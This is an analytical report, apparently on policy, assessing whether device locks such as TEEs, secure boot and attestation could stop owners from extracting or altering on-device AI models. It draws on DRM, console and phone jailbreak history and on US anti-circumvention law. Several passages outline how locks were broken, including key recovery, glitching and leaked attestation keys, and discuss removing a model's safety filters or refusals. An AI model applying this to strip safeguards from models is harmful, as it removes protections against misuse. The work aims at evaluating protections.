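In the original design, Intel kept a secret master table of numbers, M. Each device had a public list of ones and zeros, and a secret list that Intel calculated by multiplying M by the public list. Suppose M = [2 1; 1 3]. A player with the public list (1, 0) gets the secret list (2, 1), and a screen with the public list (1, 1) gets the secret list (3, 4). When they connect, each combines its own secret list with the other's public list. The player calculates 2·1 + 1·1 = 3 and the screen calculates 3·1 + 4·0 = 3, so they share a key without sending it over the cable.

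But anyone who extracts both secrets can work out the master table. The player's secret is the first column of M, and subtracting it from the screen's secret gives the second column, (1, 3). The real table had 40 rows and 40 columns, so the secrets of about 40 suitable devices would be enough to recover it. Cryptographers published this weakness in 2001.

In September 2010, someone anonymously published HDCP's master table. Intel confirmed that it was genuine and said it would take legal action against anyone who built devices with it. Revoking keys could no longer help, because anyone with the table could calculate new valid keys for each device. Newer versions of HDCP use standard encryption methods without this weakness, but older equipment couldn't be fixed.

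A model maker could avoid this mistake by giving each phone an independent random key. But any master secret used to prepare keys for millions of phones is worth far more to an attacker than the key in one phone.

### Ultra HD Blu-ray and the enclave

For 4K films, the industry tried to keep its keys from PC owners. Ultra HD Blu-ray launched in 2015 with a new version of AACS that had a confidential specification. To play the discs on a PC, customers needed a processor and motherboard that supported SGX, Intel's enclave technology, as gHacks' *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* (2022) explains. CyberLink's PowerDVD player handled the disc keys inside the enclave. This is a close precedent for locking an AI model in a TEE, since the enclave had to protect a secret from someone who owned the computer and controlled its operating system.

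SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes how researchers obtained the disc keys in 2022. They ran PowerDVD on a PC that lacked the fix for Foreshadow, a flaw in Intel's processors made public in 2018, and used the flaw to extract the PC's attestation keys. They could then sign their own attestation reports and run PowerDVD's enclave code outside SGX, where they could study it. The server that issues the disc keys accepted the forged reports as genuine and sent the researchers the keys.

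Batori's 2023 talk on this work, *Full AACSess*, ended with what Batori called the "first full compromise" of the new system, and included a demonstration of an Ultra HD disc playing on an unofficial platform. The enclave had therefore resisted public analysis for about seven years, much longer than the first AACS software players. But pirated copies of Ultra HD films had been circulating since 2017, so other people had found some way to copy the films without publishing a full account of the system.

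Intel had already fixed the Foreshadow flaw, and CyberLink could have refused to serve PCs without the fix. But customers had to install the fix by hand, as an update to the motherboard's start-up software. Among the six manufacturers that *SGX.fail* examined, the typical one took 52 days to release a fix after a flaw became public. HP was the fastest at 25 days and Lenovo the slowest at 125. Requiring every fix would have locked out many paying customers, so CyberLink accepted outdated machines.

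Phones are usually much easier to update, so a model maker could be stricter. It would still have to decide what to do about phones whose manufacturers no longer provide updates.

Intel then removed SGX from its consumer processors. What Hi-Fi?'s *Intel discontinues support for UHD Blu-ray discs in its newest PC chips* attributes this to the security flaws. Intel confirms that PCs with 11th-generation Core processors or newer can't play the discs. CyberLink concluded that supporting them on newer processors and the latest versions of Windows was "no longer feasible", and dropped the feature from new versions of PowerDVD in 2023. Standalone players still work, but customers who had paid for the discs, the drive and the software could no longer play the discs on a new PC. An AI model that depends on one chip feature could become unusable in the same way.

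### Streaming and its two levels

A streaming service can respond to an attack faster than a disc maker, because the customer's player has to request a licence from a server before it can decrypt a film. Two of the main copy-protection systems for streaming are Google's Widevine and Microsoft's PlayReady, and both have a software level and a stronger hardware level. In PlayReady, these are SL2000 and SL3000. According to the news site TorrentFreak, SL3000 is for the highest-quality video, including 4K. In Widevine, the software level is L3 and the strongest hardware level is L1, which handles both the keys and the video inside a TEE.

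This division limits the damage when someone breaks the software level, because a service can send less valuable video to devices with weaker protection. A model maker could likewise send its most capable model only to phones with strong hardware protection.

People have broken Widevine's software level repeatedly. In 2020, Google took action against a browser extension that could recover Widevine's decryption keys, but similar tools appeared in 2021 and 2022. In April 2025, the owner of the subscription site OnlyFans asked the code-sharing site GitHub to remove programs, claiming they were designed to bypass Widevine. Films and series protected by Widevine almost always end up on pirate sites, though this doesn't show which level the pirates broke.

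In 2025, a leak of SL3000 certificates threatened PlayReady's hardware level without anyone having to attack a chip. Devices use these certificates to prove that they qualify for the best video, and TorrentFreak reports that pirates could use them to decrypt and redistribute high-resolution streams. Rankiteo, a company that rates cyber risks, dates the leak to August, and Red Hot Cyber reports that its source is unknown. Microsoft asked its subsidiary GitHub to remove the certificates.

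A Microsoft engineer accidentally exposed internal PlayReady code in June 2024 in a file attached to a public forum post, according to a report on CXSecurity. Security Explorations' *PlayReady Activation protocol issues (weak auth / fake client identities)* (2025) described weak checks in the service that gives Windows PCs their PlayReady identities, which made fake identities possible. The researchers had reported a related weakness in 2022, but Microsoft decided it wasn't a bug.

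Axinom's *PlayReady API*, a list of updates from a company that runs licence servers, shows that Microsoft required its partners to install new server software within six months of September 4, 2025. In February 2026, Axinom added error messages for revoked devices. Axinom doesn't connect either change with the leak. A server can stop sending licences to devices with a revoked certificate, but if many honest customers' devices share that certificate, those customers lose access too. The server also can't protect films that pirates have already decrypted.

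### What a few weeks' delay is worth

Delaying piracy can be profitable, so sellers keep paying for copy protection that eventually fails. The best evidence comes from Denuvo, which inserts checks into a PC game's code to stop unlicensed copies from running. In 2024, William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, published a study of 86 Denuvo games released on the Steam store between September 2014 and December 2022.

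Publishers may choose to protect the games they expect to sell best, so simply comparing protected games with unprotected ones would be misleading. As TweakTown explains, Volckmann studied only games with Denuvo, which were cracked at unpredictable times. He could therefore compare the revenue of cracked games with that of similar games whose protection still held. heise online's *Games* reports that more expensive or better-reviewed games were not cracked any faster, which makes the comparison more convincing. The revenue figures are estimates, though, which Volckmann based on the number of user reviews and players, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*.

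According to WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024), the loss depends heavily on when the crack appears.

| When someone cracks the game | Estimated loss of total revenue |
|---|---|
| In the first week | About 20% |
| After six weeks | About 5% |
| After 12 weeks | Close to zero |

For a game that would otherwise earn $10 million, six weeks of protection would therefore save about $1.5 million. News reports give different figures for the average loss. Slashdot puts it at 19 percent, while heise online reports that revenue over the first 12 weeks was 15 percent lower on average, with a median of 20 percent. In both accounts the loss comes early, and Volckmann concludes that publishers could remove Denuvo after 12 weeks at little cost and might gain sales from people who dislike it.

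By 2026, Denuvo often couldn't protect a game for even a few weeks. Pirates had begun to run a hypervisor beneath Windows that gives false answers when Denuvo checks the processor. Denuvo can't easily detect this, because the hypervisor has more control over the computer than Windows does. TechSpot reports that pirates got past the protection on two major releases, *Resident Evil: Requiem* and *Crimson Desert*, within hours. Conventional cracks had also returned in late 2025, according to Outlook Respawn. *Denuvo cracked* (Fontana, 2026) says that by the end of April, people had reportedly cracked practically all single-player games that used Denuvo.

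Irdeto, the company that owns Denuvo, told TorrentFreak that it was working on countermeasures. Tom's Hardware reports that it also promised not to go deeper into the operating system, which rules out one obvious response to an attack from beneath Windows. The FPS Review's *Denuvo Has Been Broken* explains that users of the bypass typically have to switch off secure boot and other Windows protections. This leaves their computers much more open to malware, and some people will decide not to take that risk for a free game.

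ASGARD and AISeal also put a hypervisor beneath the operating system, but they use it to protect secrets from an attacker who has taken over the operating system. Whichever side controls the lowest layer of software has the advantage, so both designs depend on secure boot to keep the attacker from replacing the hypervisor. A game could probably block the current bypass by requiring proof from the hardware that secure boot is on, but this would also shut out customers whose PCs can't provide it.

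### Why a safety lock has to last longer

A lock that delays copying by a few months can be profitable for an AI company, as it is for a game publisher, so the company could be quite satisfied with one that does little for safety. The risk of misuse lasts beyond the 12 weeks after which game sales fall off. Suppose a model could help someone cause serious harm for five years after its release, and an owner extracts the weights after six weeks. That delay would have spared a game publisher most of its losses, but the dangerous model would be in circulation for 254 of the 260 weeks, or 98 percent of the time.

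However, model weights may be easier to keep secret than the record of film DRM suggests. Studios needed their discs to play on equipment from many companies, including software players on ordinary PCs, and attackers could choose the weakest. The first AACS keys that attackers extracted all came from software players. Apple, by contrast, designs the phone's processor, operating system and language model, and doesn't have to license its keys to anyone else. Its engineers could still make a mistake, but attackers would have fewer products to search for one.

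## Locked consoles, phones and graphics cards

The locks on game consoles and phones are mainly there to block software that the maker hasn't signed, whereas protecting a film depends above all on secrecy, because one readable copy is enough for everyone. Since console and phone locks protect integrity, they are the closest precedent for a device that refuses an altered model.

| Device | Launch | First public defeat | Time it held | Cause |
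|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | November 2001 | 2002 | Less than a year | A secret key that someone could read off the wiring between two chips |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | January 2010 | About 3 years | An electrical disturbance, combined with Sony's own Linux option |
| iPhone | June 2007 | July 2007 | Less than two weeks | Weak protections in the first software |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | March 2026 | About 12 years | Two voltage disturbances during the boot ROM's work |
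| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | 13 months | A flaw in the boot ROM |

In the table, a lock counts as defeated once someone has publicly shown how to run unsigned software with control over the main system. Some cases are borderline. Hackers demonstrated control of early Switch software at a conference in December 2017, four months before the flaw listed here became public.

The list is also skewed toward famous cases. People still write about the first Xbox because its lock failed so badly, and about the Xbox One because its lock held for so long. A lock on an obscure device may last only because nobody wants to break it, so how long a lock lasts reflects attackers' interest as well as the lock's quality.

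### Two early failures

Microsoft built the first Xbox largely from PC parts and subsidised it, expecting to earn the money back on games. Steil (2005), in *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System*, explains how the console's lock failed. The first start-up code and its key were inside a support chip, and travelled to the processor over a connection that Microsoft's developers thought was too fast to tap. Andrew Huang, then a doctoral student at MIT, built a device that tapped it. After he published his findings, other people noticed that the start-up code's check on the next program did nothing, because Microsoft had used a cipher that can't detect changes. Soon owners could solder in a modchip, a small circuit that let the console run copied games and other unsigned software.

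Steil also thinks that Microsoft gave too many groups a reason to break its lock. It used the same lock against pirates, hobbyists who wrote their own programs, and people who wanted a cheap Linux computer. Sony officially supported Linux on the PlayStation 2, so Linux enthusiasts left that console's lock alone.

Sony offered Linux on the PlayStation 3 too, and the lock held for about three years. But in January 2010 the hacker George Hotz used the Linux option as the starting point for an attack on the hypervisor beneath it. Sony responded by removing the option in an update. That December, the hacker group fail0verflow revealed a mistake in how Sony signed its software. Each signature contains a number

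s = (h + r · x) / k

where h is a fingerprint of the software, x is Sony's secret key, k is a number that must be random and new each time, and r is a public number calculated from k. Sony had reused k. Two signatures then give two equations with only two unknowns, x and k, which anyone can solve. (Real signatures use a special kind of arithmetic, but the reasoning is the same.)

Someone with the maker's signing key doesn't have to defeat the lock on each device, because every device that trusts the key will accept whatever that person signs. A model maker would have to guard its signing key as carefully as its weights. The key should be easier to protect because the maker never has to ship it to customers, but attackers obtained Sony's key even though Sony never shipped it.

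### The Switch's permanent flaw

The Nintendo Switch used Nvidia's Tegra X1 processor, whose boot ROM has a recovery mode for repairing devices over USB. A flaw in that mode let anyone with physical access to the console run their own code before any signature check. Temkin reported in *Vulnerability Disclosure* that the flaw compromises everything that depends on the processor's secure start-up and exposes secrets fused into the chip.

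Several people found the flaw independently. fail0verflow's *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* says it was so obvious that someone would inevitably publish it. The group had hesitated to publish because earlier console hacks had helped pirates. It told Google about the flaw, since some Android devices use the same chip, and planned to wait 90 days before publishing. Someone else leaked the flaw two days before the deadline.

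An owner needed only a computer, a cable and a bit of wire, but had to repeat the attack each time the console started. The attack didn't have to change anything in the console's storage, so the existing software couldn't detect it. Nintendo could correct the boot ROM only in the factory. By the time it began selling consoles with corrected chips, there were well over 15 million vulnerable ones, according to Wccftech's *New Nintendo Switch Units Can’t Be Exploited via the “Fusée Gelée” Hack*.

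Nintendo still had some control through its online services. Engadget's *Hackers find an 'unpatchable' way to breach the Nintendo Switch* (2018) pointed out that the company might be able to detect hacked consoles and bar them from online play. A ban matters to someone who wants to play with friends, but it wouldn't matter to someone who bought an old console second-hand to copy a model's weights.

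The Switch 2 has done better so far. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers discover Nintendo Switch 2 exploit one day after launch* reports that a developer ran a small piece of unapproved code on it one day after its June 2025 launch, but did not gain control of the operating system. *Switch 2* (Noorali, 2026) describes another exploit in July 2026 that worked offline but still didn't allow pirated games or altered system software.

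### iPhones after checkm8

In 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an attack on the boot ROM of every iPhone from the 4S to the X. It required physical access and had to be run again each time the phone started, as Schneier on Security's *New Unpatchable iPhone Exploit Allows Jailbreaking* explains. The attack didn't break the Secure Enclave.

Apple couldn't repair those phones, but it could stop giving them new software. Corellium's *iOS/iPadOS 26 and the “Trust, but Can’t Verify” Crisis* notes that the iPhone X can't run anything later than iOS 16, so the flaw gradually became less useful for studying current versions of iOS.

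Nobody published a comparable flaw in a newer iPhone for almost seven years, until the security company Paradigm Shift released usbliter8 in June 2026. It affects the iPhone XS through the iPhone 11. MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026) reports that the cause seems to be a bug in the USB hardware, and that the A14 and later chips are safe because they configure a memory protection correctly. Sims reports in *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years* that the attack requires physical access and a Raspberry Pi. Ledger's earlier observation that nobody had published such flaws in newer processors is now out of date.

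Most recent jailbreaks attack the operating system instead. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Gets First Jailbreak Thanks to Dopamine* (2026) reports that the first jailbreak for iOS 26 appeared 326 days after that version's release. The jailbreak works only on phones with A12 or A13 chips that still run 26.0 or 26.0.1. iClarified's *iPhone Jailbreak Guide* (2026) described the situation in August 2026 as follows.

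| iPhone | Latest version with a public jailbreak | Known boot ROM flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and X | iOS 16.7.16 | checkm8 |
| XS and XR | iOS 18.7.1 | usbliter8 |
| 11 | iOS 26.0.1 | usbliter8 |
| 12 to 15 | iOS 17.3.1 | None |
| 16 and 17 | None | None |

Apple's built-in language model needs at least an iPhone 15 Pro and iOS 18.1. No public jailbreak in the table covers that combination, so iPhone owners have no ready-made tool for altering the model. They also generally can't go back to an older version of iOS.

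Apple has made software attacks harder. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes a memory protection system that took five years to develop. The newest iPhones attach a secret tag to each small piece of memory, and the chip blocks a program that tries to access memory with the wrong tag. From iOS 26.1, Apple can also send small security fixes for components such as Safari without a full system update, according to Elcomsoft's *New Security Features and Low-Level Extraction of iOS 26*.

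This is good evidence that a phone maker can keep ordinary owners from altering built-in software for years. It's weaker evidence about secrecy, because governments and spyware companies have used unpublished iPhone exploits.

### Twelve years of the Xbox One

Microsoft designed the Xbox One on the assumption that its owner would attack it. Chen (2019), in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, explains that its engineers treated everything the processor reads from flash, the hard drive and even working memory as untrustworthy. They developed a custom chip with AMD for this purpose. In 2019, Chen could say that nobody had cracked the console to enable piracy or cheating in nearly six years. (He said the same of the PlayStation 4, although hackers had already published attacks that let people run pirated games on it.)

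The design also limited the damage from a successful attack. According to Markus Gaasedelen's description of his talk *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), Microsoft protected each layer of software separately and tied it to keys that changed between versions, so someone who broke one version couldn't decrypt the next. The boot ROM was the only critical code that Microsoft couldn't replace.

The first widely reported attack, Collateral Damage, came in July 2024. It used an app from Microsoft's store to take over the part of the system where apps run. De Meo, in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online*, reports that one of the attack's developers didn't consider it a jailbreak, because owners can get control of the same part by switching on the console's official developer mode. Microsoft fixed the flaw and removed the app from the store.

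But people did copy decrypted games. Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024) describes a separate method that worked from inside a running game on some system versions. A developer who worked on Collateral Damage writes that the team hadn't expected the games to be readable from inside a running game, in the Hacker News discussion *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, which crtasm posted.

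The console's secrets therefore leaked while its deepest integrity check was still intact. The system that runs a game has to be able to read it, and an attacker found a way to read it from inside that system without controlling the whole console. A model in a TEE could leak in the same way if the program that runs it has a flaw, even if secure boot and the hypervisor work perfectly.

Gaasedelen presented an attack on the boot ROM itself in March 2026. Like the attack on Tesla's driving computer, it works by disturbing the chip's voltage. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* explains that two disturbances have to succeed in the same start-up, and that each works about 1 percent of the time. Together they succeed about once in 10,000 attempts:

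0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

At one attempt per second, a successful attack would take 10,000 seconds on average, or just under three hours. Finding the right settings took far longer and required millions of trial runs. The attack gives complete control of the console, including the ability to decrypt its system software and games. Microsoft can't patch the flaw.

The attack affects the original 2013 model. Participants in the Hacker News discussion said Microsoft added more protection against such disturbances in later versions. Microsoft had stopped making the Xbox One by the end of 2020, so the lock held for as long as the console was in production.

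The console's protection would also have lasted long enough for many safety purposes. It is hard to judge how much the design contributed, because Microsoft sold many of the same games for Windows PCs, where pirates could copy them more easily. Participants in the discussion disagree about how many people seriously tried to hack the console.

### Nvidia's limit on mining

Consoles and phones check who signed a program. In 2021, Nvidia tried to restrict what owners could calculate on its graphics cards, which is closer to an approval check for AI models. People were buying the cards to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and there weren't enough left for gamers. The GeForce RTX 3060, released that February, had a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved the mining speed. Games and other calculations ran normally.

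Nvidia said that removing the limiter would be difficult because the driver, the chip and the card's firmware checked one another through a secure handshake. Within three weeks, Nvidia released a test driver for developers that accidentally included internal code switching off the limiter in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already downloaded it and kept sharing it.

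The driver was genuine, so nobody had to break the handshake. A lock that accepts anything its maker signs will also accept software the maker signed by mistake. An AI company could make the same mistake by signing an internal version of a model that it hadn't yet trained to refuse harmful requests. Every locked phone would accept that version, at least until an update blocked it.

In May 2021, Nvidia began selling a revised RTX 3060 that needed a newer driver, and it extended the limiter to other cards. That August, the mining program NBMiner raised limited cards to about 70 percent of their full mining speed. In May 2022, about 15 months after the first limited card launched, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of them. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, which removed the main reason for the limiter.

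Nvidia had strong technical advantages because it made the chips, firmware and drivers, and its limiter had to recognise only one well-known calculation. But miners earned more with every increase in speed, so they had a stronger incentive to defeat the limiter than most people who want an uncensored chatbot would have to defeat a check on AI models. The limiter may still have done some good before it failed, because miners would pay less for a card they expected to run at half speed. Deterring people with an approval check for models would be harder, since a model that runs at half speed is still useful.

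### Android's leaked attestation keys

Many Android phones officially let their owners unlock the start-up software and install another operating system. This removes much of the reason to attack the lock, but banks and other companies may not want their apps to run on an unlocked phone. They can check using attestation, in which the phone reports whether its start-up software is locked and signs the report with a key whose certificate leads back to Google.

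Owners have got past this check with attestation keys leaked from other phones. On an unlocked phone, software can intercept an app's request and return a false report signed with one of these keys. The signature is valid, so the phone appears to the server to be locked. The owner doesn't have to break into the TEE on their own phone, and many people can use the same leaked key.

Google can revoke a leaked key once it learns of the leak, but people then look for another. Revocation can also affect honest customers because older phones share keys. Android's compatibility rules suggest using the same key for 100,000 phones so that apps can't use it to identify individuals.

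Newer phones receive temporary certificates from Google over the internet instead of relying on a shared factory key. A leaked certificate eventually expires, and Google can refuse to renew it for one phone without affecting the others. But an owner can still pretend to have an older phone if the app accepts older phones.

A model maker that used attestation to decide which phones may receive its weights would therefore face the same choice CyberLink faced with outdated PCs. It could exclude older phones, including those owned by honest customers, or accept attestation reports that may be forged.

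### What the durable locks shared

Among these devices, the Xbox One and recent iPhones have the best records. Two products are too few to prove why a lock lasts, but their designs and the failures of the other devices suggest that four features help.

The first is an official way for owners to run their own code. The Xbox One's developer mode let hobbyists write software for the console without breaking its lock. Steil's account of the PlayStation 2 supports the idea that this reduces the number of attackers. The PlayStation 3 is a partial counterexample, because Hotz started his attack from the Linux option that should have kept hobbyists happy. Recent iPhones have held up against attacks without offering owners full control, so an official option isn't essential.

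A lock on one company's model could easily have this feature, because the phone could protect the built-in assistant and still let owners install and fine-tune any other model. Someone who wanted to teach a model Welsh grammar would then have no reason to attack the lock. An approval check would instead give hobbyists, researchers and small companies the same reason to break the lock as people with harmful aims, much as the lock on the first Xbox did.

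Online services also helped console makers deter tampering. An owner who alters a console may lose access to multiplayer games, and Tom's Hardware reports that Nintendo has said it may disable consoles used to modify its account services. An AI company could do something similar by pairing the phone's model with a larger one on a server and refusing to serve altered phones. This would probably deter most owners, but not someone who uses a spare phone or wants the model because it works offline.

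Any phone maker that controls its own software can release updates quickly. Updates work best when the keys also change between versions, as on the Xbox One, so that an attack on the old version doesn't expose the next model. As with films, this does little to protect copies customers already have. Console makers could accept that because they kept releasing new games, and an AI company that regularly replaces its models might accept it too.

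The hardest feature to add is a chip designed to resist tampering by its owner. The Xbox One shows that a mass-market product can have one, which weakens MediaTek's argument that consumer chips can't reasonably defend against physical attack. But Microsoft had a strong commercial reason to pay for this protection, because piracy threatened the game sales that made the console profitable. A phone maker earns most of its money from selling the phone, so it would need another reason to spend more on every chip, such as a very valuable model of its own, a customer willing to pay for the protection, or a legal duty to provide it.

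## What the law says about breaking a lock and about installing one

The law can support a weak lock by punishing people who break it or distribute tools for breaking it. It can also require manufacturers to install a lock they wouldn't otherwise have paid for. Legislators wrote most of these rules for films, games, radios and printers, and no court seems to have decided whether people may alter an AI model on their own device. We therefore largely have to infer from older cases how the rules would apply.

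### The American ban on breaking locks

The main US anti-circumvention law, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, prohibits circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. According to the text of the law in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, circumventing includes decrypting a work, or bypassing or switching off the measure, without the copyright owner's authority.

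Even a weak lock "effectively" controls access to a work if people normally need information or a process authorised by the copyright owner to get at it. In 2000, a New York court applied the law to the encryption on DVDs, although its keys were short enough for a home computer to guess. A model maker could therefore get legal protection for quite a weak lock.

The ban on the act of bypassing a lock covers only measures that control access. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* gives the example of decrypting a Blu-ray disc to play it on an unauthorised device. Bypassing a measure that only prevents copying isn't banned in itself, although making the copy may infringe copyright. Encryption of a model's weights looks like an access control. A check that stops a phone from running altered weights is harder to classify if the owner can already read the originals.

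The law separately bans making, importing, offering or providing a tool if its main purpose is circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if the seller markets it for circumvention. This ban also covers tools for defeating copy controls.

In a civil case, a court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. Criminal penalties apply only to people who break the law wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A first offence carries up to five years in prison and a $500,000 fine. An owner who alters a model at home for personal use would therefore face a lawsuit at most. The maker would first have to find out, and it could not do so remotely if the phone stayed offline.

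### What the exemptions let an owner do

One of Section 1201's permanent exemptions lets people who lawfully use a program break a lock to learn what they need to make an independently written program work with it. They may also develop and share tools for this purpose. A developer could perhaps use this exemption to connect a new app to a phone's built-in assistant, but it doesn't cover retraining the assistant.

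The exemption for security testing requires permission from the computer's owner or operator, which people testing their own phones already have. The tester's sole purpose must be to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith. Someone who checks whether a phone protects its model properly and tells the manufacturer would meet that requirement, but someone who wants a chatbot with fewer refusals would not.

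Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights. The current exemptions took effect in October 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). One lets owners "jailbreak" a smartphone to run lawfully obtained apps or to remove software. This seems to let them install another company's model, including one that doesn't refuse requests.

The phone exemption might even cover removing a safety filter, since a filter is a separate program and the exemption allows the "removal of software". Nobody seems to have tested that reading. The exemption for voice assistants also allows owners to remove software but, unlike the phone exemption, only if they aren't trying to get unauthorised access to other copyrighted works.

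The repair exemption for consumer devices is less useful to an owner who wants to alter a model. It defines repair as making a device work again according to its original specifications, and a model that refuses harmful requests already works as specified.

Car owners have a broader exemption, which lets them break a lock when necessary to lawfully modify a vehicle function. This could include changing a driving model, but the change must still comply with transport and environmental rules. The exemption also excludes programs that drivers get through a separate subscription, so it might not cover a driver-assistance feature sold by the month.

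| What the person does in the US | How section 1201 probably treats it |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks a phone to install another model | Allowed by a temporary exemption |
| Removes a separate safety filter from a phone | Arguably allowed as removing software |
| Tests a phone's protection for security flaws | Allowed if done in good faith and within the exemption's conditions |
| Decrypts a built-in model's weights to remove its refusals | No exemption clearly fits, so it depends on what the lock protects |
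| Gives other owners a program that decrypts the weights | Covered by the ban on tools, if the lock qualifies for protection |
| Fine-tunes an openly published model | Not covered, because there is no lock to break |

The temporary exemptions protect only the act of circumvention, and the law explicitly provides that they are no defence against a claim under the ban on tools. An owner may have the right to jailbreak a phone, but most owners need someone else's program to do it, and whoever supplies that program risks a lawsuit unless it fits one of the permanent exemptions.

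### The refused exemption for AI research

In the 2024 rulemaking, researchers asked for an exemption to study the trustworthiness of generative AI. They wanted to examine biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing outputs. They said section 1201 deterred them because they might have to get around safeguards on online platforms, such as account checks.

According to the Federal Register's summary, opponents replied that the request was premature and so broad that it could cover products as unrelated as Blu-ray players. They also said the researchers hadn't explained which locks they needed to break. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency that the Register of Copyrights must consult, supported an exemption. It thought that section 1201 didn't apply to most of the planned research but that certain prompts could count as circumvention.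 It also accepted researchers' claims that fear of the law was holding back their work.

The Register recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian agreed. The Register had narrowed the request to AI that companies provide as an online service, and found that the researchers' difficulties came from the platforms' control over those services. A company can close a researcher's account whether or not section 1201 exists. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the decision wasn't a judgment on the policy behind the research, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

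This reasoning doesn't carry over to a model on a phone. The researcher already has the device, so the lock and the law that protects it may be the only obstacles. An exemption request limited to models on lawfully acquired devices would avoid the Register's main objection. Some of that research may already be legal, because the existing exemption for good-faith security research covers computer programs on such devices. But it is debatable whether a model has a security flaw if it answers harmful requests.

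The next rulemaking is under way. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Office reviewed 43 renewal petitions. In a notice dated October 28, 2026, it proposed to renew every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which needs fuller consideration. It grouped that exemption and the requests for new or broader ones into ten classes. Supporters' comments are due December 7, 2026, opponents' February 22, 2027, and replies March 22, 2027. Renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

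The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists petitions covering phone and voice-assistant jailbreaking, vehicle modification and security research. Owners' rights are therefore likely to stay much as they are, but they depend on a decision that officials have to repeat every three years. The Register, Shira Perlmutter, has told Congress that it should consider making some exemptions permanent, according to ARL's *US Copyright Register Perlmutter Addresses Law and Policy Issues During Oversight Hearing*.

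### Whether anyone owns the copyright in weights

Section 1201 protects locks on copyrighted works, and a model's weights may not be one.

US copyright requires a human author and some creativity. In *Feist* (1991), the Supreme Court refused to protect an ordinary telephone directory because hard work alone isn't enough for copyright. In 2025, a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a machine can't be the only author of a copyrighted work. People choose a model's design, training data and training goals, but an algorithm then calculates its billions of weights. Nobody chooses the value of a particular weight or could predict it beforehand.

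Makers can reply that a photographer doesn't choose the colour of every pixel either. If the developers' choices shape the weights enough, the weights might count as their expression. A court is now considering this kind of argument for pictures. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from May 2026* (2026), Ankit Sahni sued the Copyright Office after it refused to register an image that an AI tool had made from his own sunset photograph. The Office said the image lacked human expression.

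The photographer has a stronger claim to copyright, though, because a photographer can look at the picture and choose it for what it expresses, while a developer chooses weights for how well the model performs. Copyright doesn't protect methods of operation, and weights are close to being one, since they are a table of numbers that makes a program work. They also don't fit neatly into the legal definition of a computer program as a set of instructions, because they are mostly data that the instructions use.

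The weights could contain works by other people. According to a 2025 draft report from the Copyright Office, summarised in Mondaq's *SCOTUS Ruling Re-opens The Door On The Copyright Office’s AI Training Report* (2026), models can potentially memorise and reproduce protected expression. If a model has memorised a chapter of a novel, the lock arguably controls access to that chapter. But section 1201 protects a measure applied with the copyright owner's authority, and the novelist may never have authorised the lock.

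Makers already act as though they own copyright in weights. After the weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked in 2023, Meta sent a copyright takedown notice to GitHub, which removed a program that downloaded them. The weights stayed available through file sharing, and no court ruled on Meta's claim.

A maker's safest legal strategy is to put the weights behind the same lock as code that is definitely copyrighted because programmers wrote it, such as the operating system, the filters and the software that runs the model. If an owner has to break secure boot or a TEE to reach the weights, the maker can argue that the lock also controls access to that code.

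### A garage door, a printer and a game

Courts have heard similar claims from companies whose real concern wasn't the copyrighted code. Chamberlain made garage door openers that used a changing code, and sued Skylink for selling a remote control that worked with them. In 2004, the Federal Circuit rejected the claim, holding that section 1201 bans only circumvention that is reasonably related to infringing copyright. Homeowners were entitled to use the program in their own openers, so Skylink's remote didn't help anyone infringe copyright.

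Lexmark used a chip in its toner cartridges to make its printers reject other companies' refills. It sued a company that supplied substitute chips and lost on appeal in 2004. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that the chip restricted use of the printer but didn't control access to the printer's program, because anyone who bought the printer could read the code straight from its memory. The court compared this to locking one door of a house while leaving another open.

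Blizzard, the maker of the online game *World of Warcraft*, fared better in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). MDY sold a program that played the game automatically and evaded the software Blizzard used to detect such programs. The Ninth Circuit disagreed with the Federal Circuit and held that breaking an access control can be illegal even when it has no connection with infringement. The court found that the detection software didn't control access to the game's code or its stored pictures and sounds, because players could already read those on their own computers. But the software did control access to the live game world, and MDY was liable for helping players get around it.

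Under these rulings, the maker's legal position depends on whether the owner can read the weights. If a phone keeps its model in an ordinary file and merely refuses to run an altered version, *Lexmark* and most of *MDY* favour the owner, who can already read everything the check is supposed to protect. Blizzard won on the live game world, but that might not help an AI company, because a chatbot's answers may have no human author and hence no copyright. Google would have had a weak claim over SafetyCore, which stored its model unencrypted.

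If the weights are in a TEE, the owner can't argue that the lock left another way to reach them. Under *MDY*, the maker should win if the lock protects either copyrighted weights or copyrighted code, even if the owner never shares a copy. Under *Chamberlain*, the maker would also need to show that bypassing the lock was reasonably connected with infringement. That would be fairly easy if the weights are copyrighted, because fine-tuning starts with copying them, although the owner could argue fair use. If only the surrounding code is copyrighted, the owner can argue that they bypassed its protection only to reach the weights. *MDY* may matter more in practice because the Ninth Circuit includes California, where Apple and Google have their headquarters.

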